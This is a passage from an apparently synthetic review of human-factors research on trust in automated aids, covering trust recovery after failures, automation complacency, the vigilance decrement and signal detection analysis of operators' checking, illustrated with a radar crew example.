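| Second experiment, malfunction, not informed | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, informed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Among drivers without the information, trust fell by about half a point after a malfunction and recovered almost completely after a single manoeuvre. After a few more manoeuvres, their trust did not differ significantly from that of drivers who had seen no malfunction. The informed drivers' trust did not drop significantly after a malfunction. The information also did not lower trust before the drive, although people often worry that explaining how a machine can fail will do so.

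These results are evidence against a general rule that a first failure does lasting damage to trust. But they come from groups of 11 to 16 people, and studies that small could easily miss a modest lasting loss. The malfunction was also mild. The car alerted the driver to its failure and stopped safely, whereas the spacecraft aid presented wrong diagnoses the same way as right ones. A student who caught one of those errors had reason to doubt every later diagnosis, while a driver could still trust the car to report its faults.

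The informed drivers in the second experiment had both an explanation and a practice stop, so that experiment cannot show which one protected their trust. Drivers in the first experiment had also gone through a practice stop, but without learning its cause, and their trust still dipped. The explanation may therefore have helped more than the practice stop, although this conclusion rests on comparing two different experiments.

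Drivers in the first experiment also lost trust when the automation worked as intended. Twice during the drive, the car reached the limit of what it could handle and asked them to take over. Trust dipped and recovered after the first request. After the second, it kept falling, from 5.72 to 5.02 among drivers who had seen no malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.50 among those who had. Drivers rated their trust only once after the automation resumed, so it may have recovered later.

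Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reports a similar recovery in experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant and a driving simulator. People could regain trust lost after a fault once the machine ran without errors, and the type of failure made relatively little difference.

### Severity and later successes

The type of failure appeared to matter more to people who had money at stake. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 fee on either the robot or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident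 in the robot).

When the gripper failed to open and the robot pushed the bottle along the table, the score fell by an average of 3.40 points. When the robot froze, it fell by 2.46. The score fell less when the robot smoothly did the wrong job, by 1.68 points when it put a marker pen in a mug and by 0.67 when it threw away a stapler. It did not fall when the robot threw away a reusable thermos flask, which 42% of those who watched took for a success. How easy a task is for a person does not fully explain the pattern, since people find it as easy to tell a stapler from a bottle as to pick the bottle up. Viewers may have taken the smooth movements as proof that the robot could do the job. However, the evidence that the five failures differed in their effect was weak, narrowly missing the threshold that Violette and colleagues had set for strong evidence.

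Every participant then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded. Afterwards, 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, although it had neither apologised nor explained itself. People whose first video had ended in failure scored 3.88 on average, which was above their level before that video but 0.70 points below everyone else. This gap is a poor measure of the failure's own effect, because the others had seen one more success. Most of the others had also seen a failure, but the robot had corrected it in the same video. As far as the experiment could detect, an immediate correction raised the score about as much as a success with no failure before it.

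Trust recovered after one overtaking manoeuvre, two videos or about 20 diagnoses, depending on the experiment. These numbers are hard to compare, because a driver learns more from being carried past a truck than a participant learns from one correct answer in a long series. The severity of the failure probably explains some of the difference. In the military scenario of the image experiment, several participants remained wary after a severe error on the first image, even though the classifier got all the others right. One said the classifier was still "capable of making substantial mistakes".

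### Apologies and explanations after the failure

Robot designers have tried to speed up recovery by having the machine respond to its own mistakes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a small wall and counted the bricks left in storage. When it failed, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust fell sharply after a failure, and people then regained 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

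Most of the recovery was in questionnaire items about how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only in part. This is reasonable, because an apology gives an operator no information about whether the next count will be right. If the apology increases her reliance anyway, it makes her calibration worse.

Apologies do not even reliably raise trust. In Mangalindan and colleagues' hospital experiment, a denial preserved high trust better than an apology did. Freel and colleagues cite a finding by Correia and colleagues that explanations did little to repair trust after a social robot's error had serious consequences. An explanation helps an operator most when it identifies the conditions in which the aid fails, as the one about glare did, because she can then distrust the aid in those conditions and keep using it in others.

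### How disuse blocks recovery

In the spacecraft, driving and robot-video experiments, people kept seeing the aid work after it failed. The spacecraft aid offered a diagnosis for every fault, and Violette and colleagues showed both successful videos even to participants who had bet on the coin. An operator at work can often switch an aid off or ignore it, and she then misses the chance to see it work, as did the distrustful people who steered the hospital robot by hand.

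In the house-search study, some people gradually stopped using the aid in this way. Where the aid was wrong in every session, the share of participants who opened its suggestion fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. They were right to give up on it, but if someone had repaired the aid before the last search, most of them would not have found out. In the group whose aid worked only in the third session, 37% did not open its suggestion in the first search of that session, although some of them may never have used the aid.

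The group whose aid failed in the first session and then worked started at the same 54%. About half kept opening the aid's suggestions in the second session, so they could see that the advice had improved, and by the last search 69% were using the aid.

An operator who distrusts an aid can still observe how well it performs. The students who had experienced an early failure checked nearly everything, and each check gave them more evidence that the aid was working. The crew member spent several weeks treating every alert as probably wrong. If she compared each alert with the track's speed and height before dismissing it, she would have learned how often the aid was right, and her trust could have recovered. Dismissing the alerts unread would have taught her nothing about the aid, and her distrust could have lasted as long as she used it.

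## How checking declines while an aid keeps working

With each correct label from the aid, the crew member expects fewer errors. Her other tasks suffer visibly when she neglects them, so she gives them the time she used to spend on checks. She gradually checks fewer labels, and checks them less carefully, until she misses a wrong one.

Researchers have tested these steps in the laboratory, mostly one or two at a time and over no more than a few sessions.

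### When a check is worth its cost

Some of this decline is reasonable. A check takes time and attention, and skipping it does harm only if the aid is wrong. An operator who wants the lowest expected cost should check when

p · L > c

where p is the probability that the aid's output is wrong, L is the loss if an error gets through, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose that acting on a wrong label costs 200 times as much as checking one. The crew member should then check for as long as she believes that more than one label in 200, or 0.5%, is wrong.

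Her belief about p depends on the aid's record. In the running tally of the Beta model, with both starting values and both weights set to 1, the expected error rate after n correct labels and no errors is 1/(n + 2). It falls below 0.5% after 199 correct labels, or about four shifts at 50 tracks a shift. Under the rule, she should then stop checking.

An error-free record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the aid has the same small chance p of being wrong on every track, the probability of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%. This limit is approximately 3/n. After 300 correct labels, (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the aid could still plausibly be wrong 1% of the time.

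| Correct labels in a row | Shifts | Expected error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.033% | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 600 | 0.0033% | 0.010% |

An aid that is wrong 1% of the time has a 13.5% chance of producing 199 correct labels in a row. About one crew member in seven would therefore stop checking such an aid when she should continue, even though her reasoning was sound. The problem is worse when errors do more harm. If the harm from a wrong label is 10,000 times the burden of a check, she should keep checking unless the error rate is below 0.01%, and she would need about 600 shifts without an error to be 95% sure of that.

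These figures also assume that the crew member checks every label or hears about the errors from someone else. When she stops checking, she stops gathering evidence, but she keeps adding unchecked labels to the aid's record in her mind. The figures assume stable conditions too, and 300 correctly labelled airliners are little evidence of how the aid will handle small drones under jamming.

The rule also fits the finding that complacency disappeared when people had only the automation to watch. An operator with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by checking, so even a very small chance of error justifies checking.

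### Constant and varying reliability

The best-known experiments on complacency compared an aid that performed steadily with one whose performance changed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues ran an early version with 24 people on a simulated flight task (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992). Participants steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an aid monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the aid normally switched on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If the aid missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to press a key. A fault that the participant also missed corrected itself after ten seconds, so participants could easily miss one without knowing.

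There were 16 faults in every ten-minute period. For half of the participants, the aid caught the same number in each period, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over the participants, the aid's reliability was about 72% in both conditions.

In the first ten minutes, people with the steady aid and people with the changing aid did not differ significantly in how many of the aid's failures they caught. In every later ten-minute block, people with the steady aid caught significantly fewer. Those with the changing aid were catching more than 80% after the fourth block. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the aid stopped working. People who had used the steady aid then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others.

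The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports the same pattern in 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

The 1992 report explains the difference using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when they first use it, and that view grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. Someone whose aid is unpredictable has less chance to settle on a view.

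However, even the better of the steady aids missed two faults every ten minutes, and the worse one missed seven, so participants never saw a long run without errors. The experiments therefore support the idea that steady performance can reduce checking, but they are only indirect evidence about an aid that almost never fails.

People with the 56.25% aid did not catch significantly more of its failures than people with the 87.5% aid, which is also odd because the checking rule predicts that they would look much more often. With only six people at each level, the experiment could not rule out a real difference. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight simulation and did find more complacency when reliability was constantly high. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though still fewer than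 people who did the whole job by hand.

### A single failure, early or late

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real working conditions by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This difference appeared among people who had other tasks besides monitoring, as the complacency account predicts, but also among people whose only task was simple monitoring. People whose only task was complex monitoring did equally well early and late.

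The decline on the simple task resembles the way attention tires on a long watch. Half an hour is too short to tell whether the people with several tasks missed late failures because they were getting tired or because they had learned to expect none.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was poor at realistic levels of reliability, and more demanding displays made it worse. It also got worse as people gained experience with the system, which makes fatigue a less likely explanation, because tiredness from one sitting should have worn off before the next.

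Bailey and Scerbo also found that as reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. Trust may not have caused the decline, because a reliable aid also gives people fewer failures to practise on. In the dissertation behind the paper, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), Bailey found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were worse at monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had found the reverse with their "complacency potential" questionnaire, so general attitudes to machines may not reliably predict who will stop checking.

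### Near-perfect automation

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation hardly ever failed, making one miss and one false alarm in that time. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

In a sample this size, chance could move each figure by about 11 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between them. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives the operator nothing to examine.

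After the same 40 minutes with the same automation, trust had fallen among participants who detected the failures and risen among those who did not. The models of trust imply this result when an unnoticed error counts as a success.

People also overlooked misses more often than false alarms when the aids were much less reliable. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, compared with about twice as often in the near-perfect experiment. They also caught fewer failures when their workload was high.

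Participants in the 2019 experiment looked about equally at all three displays throughout and detected failures about equally well on each. If errors on each display were equally serious, following the checking rule would have meant giving most of their attention to the 70% display. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several aids tend by default to trust the system as a whole. So the crew member could check a poor classifier too little because the aids beside it work well.

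An aid can also become slightly less reliable without a single obvious failure. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which 60 people used aids that began at 75% or 90% reliability. Reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. People were more likely to report a failure when the drop was larger and when they had more trials, up to 100, to notice it. When the drop was small, they reported it less often with the aid that started at 90%.

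A person who only counted errors should find a small drop in accuracy easier to spot in the better aid. Over 100 trials, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected errors from 10 to 15, while chance typically moves the count by about 3. A drop from 75% to 70% raises them from 25 to 30, while chance typically moves the count by more than 4. A good initial record may therefore have made people slower to suspect a change. But they may also have reported failures more readily with the 75% aid because it made more errors, whether or not it had become worse.

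### Trust and gaze over three sessions

If operators shift their attention from the aid to other tasks, this should be visible in their gaze before any failure occurs. In the preprint *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) measured the trust and gaze of 75 people over three sessions. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring gauges with an alerting aid that was right 70% of the time.

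Participants' trust in the aid's performance rose over the sessions, but their trust in how it worked and in why its designers had built it stayed the same. They also looked at the gauges less and less. Whether the researchers called the aid "automation" or "autonomy" made no difference.

Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated experience helps people match their trust to what an aid can do. But people may also have looked less over time because they came to trust the aid too much, since an aid that is wrong three times in ten gives its user good reason to keep looking. Practice may also explain the decline, because people who have learned to read a gauge quickly need less time to look at it.

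Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* describes a different experiment in which trust grew only with a perfect aid, not with one that was right 70% of the time. Three sessions may give trust in a mediocre aid more time to develop than one experiment does. Yamani also calls the error rates of about 30% in the earlier experiments unrealistically high.

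In one experiment, trust explained how errors affected people's compliance with alerts, but not how errors affected their reliance on the aid when it was silent. People may therefore stop checking a silent aid for reasons that a trust questionnaire does not measure, such as habit or the demands of other work.

### Looking without taking it in

Reduced checking explains only some of the missed failures. Several students in the spacecraft experiments had opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Merritt and colleagues cite two unsuccessful attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people would see it.

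In the experiment with the near-perfect aid, people who detected the failures had looked at the central sensor feed for longer at a time and returned to it more often. Longer looks may help people notice an error, but someone who already suspects one will also look for longer.

When an operator strongly expects an aid to be right, a quick look can be nearly useless for catching its errors. Suppose the crew member glances at a track labeled as an airliner and its speed seems slightly wrong. Suppose also that such a reading is ten times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right. In her first week, she expects one label in ten to be wrong, so the glance raises the probability of an error to 53%, and she investigates. After months of correct labels, she expects one error in 300. The same glance now raises the probability to only 3%, and she has some reason to blame the odd speed on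 a gust of wind or a noisy radar.

This calculation covers evidence that the operator sees and explains away, but not the case of the spacecraft students who misremembered a reading, since they seem never to have taken in the number. In both cases, a record of where the operator looked would still register a check.

The share of errors that an operator catches is the share of outputs she checks multiplied by the chance that she recognises an error when she checks it. If the crew member at first checks every label and recognises 90% of the errors she looks at, she catches 90% of all errors. If she later checks half of the labels and recognises half of the errors she looks at, she catches 25%. Counting only her checks would understate the decline, because they fell by half while the share of errors she caught fell by almost three-quarters.

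### Does a missed failure prove poor monitoring?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticize researchers for often inferring complacency from a missed failure alone. An operator with several things to watch must look at them in turn, so even one who divides her attention perfectly will miss events that begin and end between looks. In their view, an operator is complacent only if she looks at the aid less often than an optimal monitor would.

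In the flight simulation, for example, a gauge fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half of the faults. Whether 20 seconds is too long between glances depends on how much the steering and fuel tasks matter. The participants had instructions to concentrate on those two tasks while supervising the aid, but nobody told them how serious a missed fault would be.

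Two results from that experiment suggest that people with the steady aid watched it too little. People with the changing aid caught far more failures without steering or managing fuel significantly worse, so better monitoring seems to have interfered little with their other tasks. Participants also apparently watched the 56.25% aid no more closely than the 87.5% aid, although an optimal monitor would have. Both arguments depend on finding no significant difference in small groups, so neither is conclusive.

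The objection is stronger for the near-perfect experiment. The aid missed only once in 40 minutes, so an efficient monitor might reasonably look elsewhere most of the time, and the 34% who identified the miss may have been no more diligent than the rest. But whether operators were complacent hardly matters to anyone who relies on them to catch the aid's errors, because even operators who divide their attention perfectly are a poor safeguard if about two in three overlook a miss.

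Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human factors and folk models* that the term "complacency" relabels an event without breaking it down into anything researchers can measure. If the only sign of a crew's complacency is the warning they missed, no observation could disprove the claim that complacency caused the miss.

Some official uses of "complacency" deserve this criticism. The 1992 Navy report quotes the coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of aircraft incidents. The manual defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", arising from an unjustified assumption that all is well. A coder working from a written report cannot measure a pilot's self-satisfaction.

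Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* that concepts of this kind are scientifically useful because researchers can measure them separately from the performance they are meant to explain, and can use them to make predictions that may fail. For complacency, the separate measure is how much an operator checks. Merritt and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies in which people who missed an aid's errors had looked less at the part of the screen where those errors were visible. The studies could have found the opposite, so the claim is testable.

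The reply works for experiments that record gaze or information look-ups, but it does not justify inferring complacency from the accident itself in an accident report. It also leaves open Moray and Inagaki's question of how much checking is enough. Answering that requires estimating p, L and c for each task.

### What showing failures in training can change

If error-free experience reduces checking, instructors could expose operators to some of the aid's failures before they start work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried this with 24 people on a process-control simulation. Some learned only that the aid could make mistakes, while others also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

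People who had seen the aid fail during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its advice. Their checks were still incomplete, and the training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. Those who followed one had checked especially little, but many others who checked too little did not make the error.

This agrees with the later spacecraft experiment, in which students who received a wrong diagnosis at the start checked more thoroughly for the next two hours. In both experiments, experiencing a failure changed behaviour more than being warned about failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from a wider set of studies that practice alone does not overcome complacency, that both experts and novices show it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent people from following wrong advice.

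The running tally suggests why the benefit might not last. If the crew member sees the aid make two errors in ten training cases before she starts work, the error rate she expects from it after n correct labels is 3/(n + 12) instead of 1/(n + 2). That rate falls below her 0.5% threshold after 589 labels instead of 199, so the training keeps her checking for about twelve shifts instead of four. A refresher with new failures would keep her checking longer, but it would also make the aid seem worse than it is, and she would spend time on checks that the true error rate does not justify.

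Training can also teach her where to look. If the failures she meets all involve small drones, she can check drones closely and leave most airliners unchecked, which takes less effort than checking everything a little more often. She could still miss an unexpected kind of failure.

A designer can give operators the automated task back from time to time instead of showing them failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored the automation better when the system did this, whether it timed the handover by a fixed model or by the person's performance. In another experiment in the 1992 Navy report, people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation did it about as well as before. The air-defence unit could have its crew label a few tracks by hand on every shift, although on a busy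 shift this would take up time the aid is meant to save.

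## Long watches with automated cueing

In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, even people who watched only one simple display were less likely to catch a late failure than an early one. That looks more like the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a watch goes on, than like complacency. Cueing, in which an aid marks when or where a target may be present, can keep detection up, but it can also make an operator less likely to find targets the aid doesn't mark.

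### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that they missed more blips as the hours passed, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

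Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test that Mackworth built to imitate the radar and reported in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step a second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the watcher had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. At either rate, at most about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

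Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. In another version, participants kept watch while waiting for a telephone call, which came after an hour and in which they were told to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their detection overall, but detection rose sharply once it came. Warning participants that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals made no difference.

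The call both encouraged people and interrupted them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute its effect to the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive made no difference in Mackworth's experiments.

In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. On demanding tasks, it can start within a few minutes.

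### Failing to see a signal and hesitating to report it

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from harmless events, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence, that signals give more on average than harmless events, and that the two ranges overlap. The watcher reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold, the criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the two averages, and c as the position of the criterion. With ranges of equal width, the usual formulas are

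d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of signals the watcher reports (hits) and F the share of harmless events she reports as signals (false alarms). The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A c of zero puts the criterion midway between the averages, and a higher c means more reluctance to report.

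Suppose the crew member watches a radar for two hours without an aid, and her hit rate falls from 85% in the first half-hour to 70% in the last. The figures are invented.

| Half-hour | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Fourth, if she is more reluctant to report | 70% | 1.6% | 2.67 | 0.81 |
| Fourth, if she discriminates less well | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
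| Fourth, if she looks away 18% of the time | 70% | 4.1% | 2.26 | 0.61 |

An operator who becomes more reluctant to report targets has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, whereas poorer discrimination between targets and non-targets lowers hits and raises false alarms. Periods when she looks away are harder to recognise from these rates. She reports nothing during them, so the signal detection formulas give both a stricter criterion and poorer discrimination, although neither changed while she was watching.

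Most watchers make very few false alarms. If a crew member makes none in the first half-hour, she can't make fewer in the fourth. If she has become more reluctant to report signals by then, only her hits fall, and she seems to have become worse at telling signals from noise.

Thomson and colleagues showed how this can mislead. Participants responded whenever a word named a four-legged creature (a target). One group also saw lures, words for creatures without four legs, as often as targets. Discrimination seemed to decline when the researchers analysed responses to all the words. But when they analysed only targets and lures, only the criterion had shifted. The lures had produced enough false alarms to measure.

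That experiment does not settle a dispute that began in 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion but no loss of discrimination, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Some of this measured loss may come from lapses or from too few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate accept this criticism but think it does not justify rejecting a loss of discrimination in every kind of watch.

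Recent studies have compared how often people detect faint and strong signals early and late in a watch. One found that late in the watch people discriminated signals less well, were more reluctant to report them and had more lapses of attention. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that later studies using the same method found firm evidence only for the reluctance and the lapses. If those results hold, an operator late in a watch can often still recognise a target when she looks at it, but she looks less steadily and needs more evidence before reporting it.

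### Why detection falls

Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, argue that the decrement occurs because keeping watch uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. They and their colleagues measured the speed of blood flow in arteries supplying the brain, using ultrasound. Blood flow slowed as detection declined during watches of 30 and 40 minutes. It stayed steady in people who looked at the same displays with nothing to detect, so looking at the displays does not by itself explain the drop.

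In a demanding 12-minute watch, however, detection fell while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues suggest that blood flow needs longer to change. Even so, detection can decline without the change in blood flow that they use to measure depletion.

Other psychologists blame too little stimulation, which Helton and Russell (2015) call underload, as opposed to the overload of depletion. In their view, a bored watcher misses signals because her mind wanders. In a flight simulator experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots who had more automation and no tasks to perform with it were more likely to think about unrelated matters, when they could have been planning the flight ahead. Gouraud and colleagues also cite Cummings and colleagues, who warn that higher levels of automation may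 make operators more bored.

A third explanation is that watchers may start out expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are, even if they are neither tired nor bored. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this. Observers at first reported more signals than there were, and their reports then fell towards the true number. This adjustment is sensible, but it still leads watchers to miss more targets.

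Some existing results suggest that adjustment is not the full explanation. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, although a break should not make anyone forget how rare the skips were. People also detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. Depletion explains that result better, since each event takes effort to judge. It also fits the finding that people do worse when events come at irregular times, because they cannot take short rests between events.

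Results from complex displays are harder to explain. Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in detection, although participants missed signals throughout. Depletion would suggest a larger decline in such a demanding watch. Underload could explain why there wasn't one, but Jerison found that detection fell from the first signal when people watched three displays.

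In a sharper test, experimenters would tell practised watchers the true target rate beforehand and mix a few unmistakable signals with faint ones. If detection declines because watchers adjust to the target rate, it should then hardly fall. If it declines because their minds wander, they should start missing even the unmistakable signals, mostly when they report unrelated thoughts. If their ability to discriminate is depleted, detection of the faint signals should fall most. The test would also need enough harmless lookalikes to produce false alarms. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every watch, and that several causes often operate at once.

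### What a reliable cue changes

In 1999 Hitchcock and colleagues used a simulated air traffic display to test whether cues could stop detection from declining during a long watch. Participants looked for pairs of aircraft on a collision course. Those who received reliable cues detected about as many at the end as at the start, while detection fell considerably among those without cues. The researchers argued that cues let people conserve mental resources because they needed to look only when prompted.

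Their 2003 experiment compared three groups, whose cues were 100%, 80% or 40% reliable, with a fourth that had no cue. The display changed 30 times a minute for 40 minutes, and each picture lasted 0.3 seconds. The cue was a recorded voice saying "look" to announce that a collision course would appear in one of the next five pictures. University of Cincinnati's *The Hard Work of Vigilance Can Improve on Cue* (2003) reports that participants knew how reliable their cues were. To control for the sound of a voice, the group without cues heard "logged" after each response.

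All four groups began with similar detection performance, but only the group with perfect cues maintained it. By the end, the 80% group ranked second, followed by the 40% group and the group without cues. When the aircraft were faint, blood flow on the right side of the brain fell in almost the same pattern. When they were clearly visible, cueing made no difference to blood flow, although detection performance followed the same order overall.

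Joel Warm, one of the researchers, concluded that unreliable cues may bring no real benefit while taking up considerable attention. The group results are more favorable to imperfect cues, since even the 40% group finished ahead of the group without cues. But these participants knew how far to trust their cues, while an operator with a new aid has to learn this and may misjudge it.

Besides letting the operator rest, cues may help by making targets much less rare when she looks, which should make her readier to report one. If one of the five pictures after a perfect cue contains a collision course, the chance for each picture is 20%. Without cues, the chance was 3.3% in a later use of the task, described in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The blood-flow results support the rest explanation for faint aircraft, but they don't rule out this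 second effect.

### The targets without a cue

With perfect cues, participants could safely ignore the display between prompts. Warm and colleagues expected imperfect cues to help less because operators would have to keep watching in case the aid missed a target. This reasoning applies to aids that miss some targets. If an aid made only false alarms, the operator could still rest while it was silent.

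The aid also makes the remaining targets rarer. Take the poorer radar aid described earlier, which flagged 9 of 10 hostile tracks and 20 of 990 harmless ones. Without the aid, 1% of the tracks the crew member looks at are hostile. Among the tracks it leaves unflagged, only 1 in 971 is. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a miss and a false alarm count equally, signal detection theory puts her best criterion at

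c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of tracks that are hostile. Her hit rate is then the share of a normal curve below d′/2 − c. With d′ set at 3, the results are:

| Tracks she is judging | Share hostile | Hostile tracks she reports |
|---|---|---|
| All tracks, no aid | 1% | 49% |
| Tracks the aid flags | 31% | 89% |
| Tracks the aid leaves unflagged | 0.1% | 21% |

With the aid, she catches about 82% of all hostile tracks, compared with 49% alone. But she is less than half as likely to report a hostile track if the aid has missed it, even though her eyesight and attention are the same. A unit that counted only total detections would see a large improvement and overlook this loss.

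Higher stakes would reduce the loss but not remove it. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, she reports 77% of hostile tracks without the aid and 49% of those the aid leaves unflagged. The calculation also assumes that she finds the aid's misses as easy to recognise as any other target. If the aid misses a target because the target is small or faint, she will probably find it harder to recognise too.

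People shift in the direction this formula predicts, though they don't follow it exactly. Baddeley and Colquhoun had participants look for a slightly enlarged disk in a row of six, and varied the share of rows with a target from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common. Instructions may offset the effect. Dixon and colleagues' students, who knew to expect misses, overlooked very few of them, though the session was short and misses were common.

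### Laboratory watches and real ones

Laboratory watches are much shorter than most real ones. The brief test that Warm and colleagues used lasts 12 minutes, a simulated rail-control task in *Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in Novel Task Performance* lasted 20, and the cueing experiment lasted 40. Mackworth's two-hour watch was long by laboratory standards. The systematic review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reports that air traffic controllers regularly work shifts of more than six hours.

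If most of the decline on a simple display comes in the first 35 minutes, a 40-minute session should capture much of it. It can't show what happens in the fifth hour, when the operator may be hungry or sleepy as well as bored. Targets are also far more common in the laboratory, where a collision course appears about once a minute (3.3% of pictures, at 30 pictures a minute). An operator on a real watch may see no target for days.

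The military tasks differ from one another too. A wartime radar operator searched one screen for faint blips, much like Mackworth's participants. *Cyber Vigilance*, by Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, describes defending computer networks as long, repetitive duty with few critical signals and little control over events, which is also close to the laboratory task. An air-defence crew handles tracks, radio calls and several displays at once. Adams's results with many sources may be a better guide to this work than Mackworth's clock test, so a test of such crews might look for a steady rate of missed targets as well as a decline in detection.

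### Decline within a watch and over months

A half-hour's rest restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, so commanders can limit the decline within a watch by rotating operators. Bailey and Scerbo's results over three sessions suggest that rest may help much less when an operator has stopped checking because, after months of correct labels, she expects no errors.

Experience can make people better at a task. At a symposium in 1961, one researcher reported that observers made more correct reports and fewer false ones from one day to the next, which Broadbent took as a sign of better discrimination. Fisk and Schneider found that people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline during a watch. Over several months, an operator could therefore become better at recognising a target but less inclined to look for one.

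In several studies, people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the rate during the test. Training with plenty of targets may help an operator keep detecting rare ones for a while. None of these studies followed anyone through months with almost no signals, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

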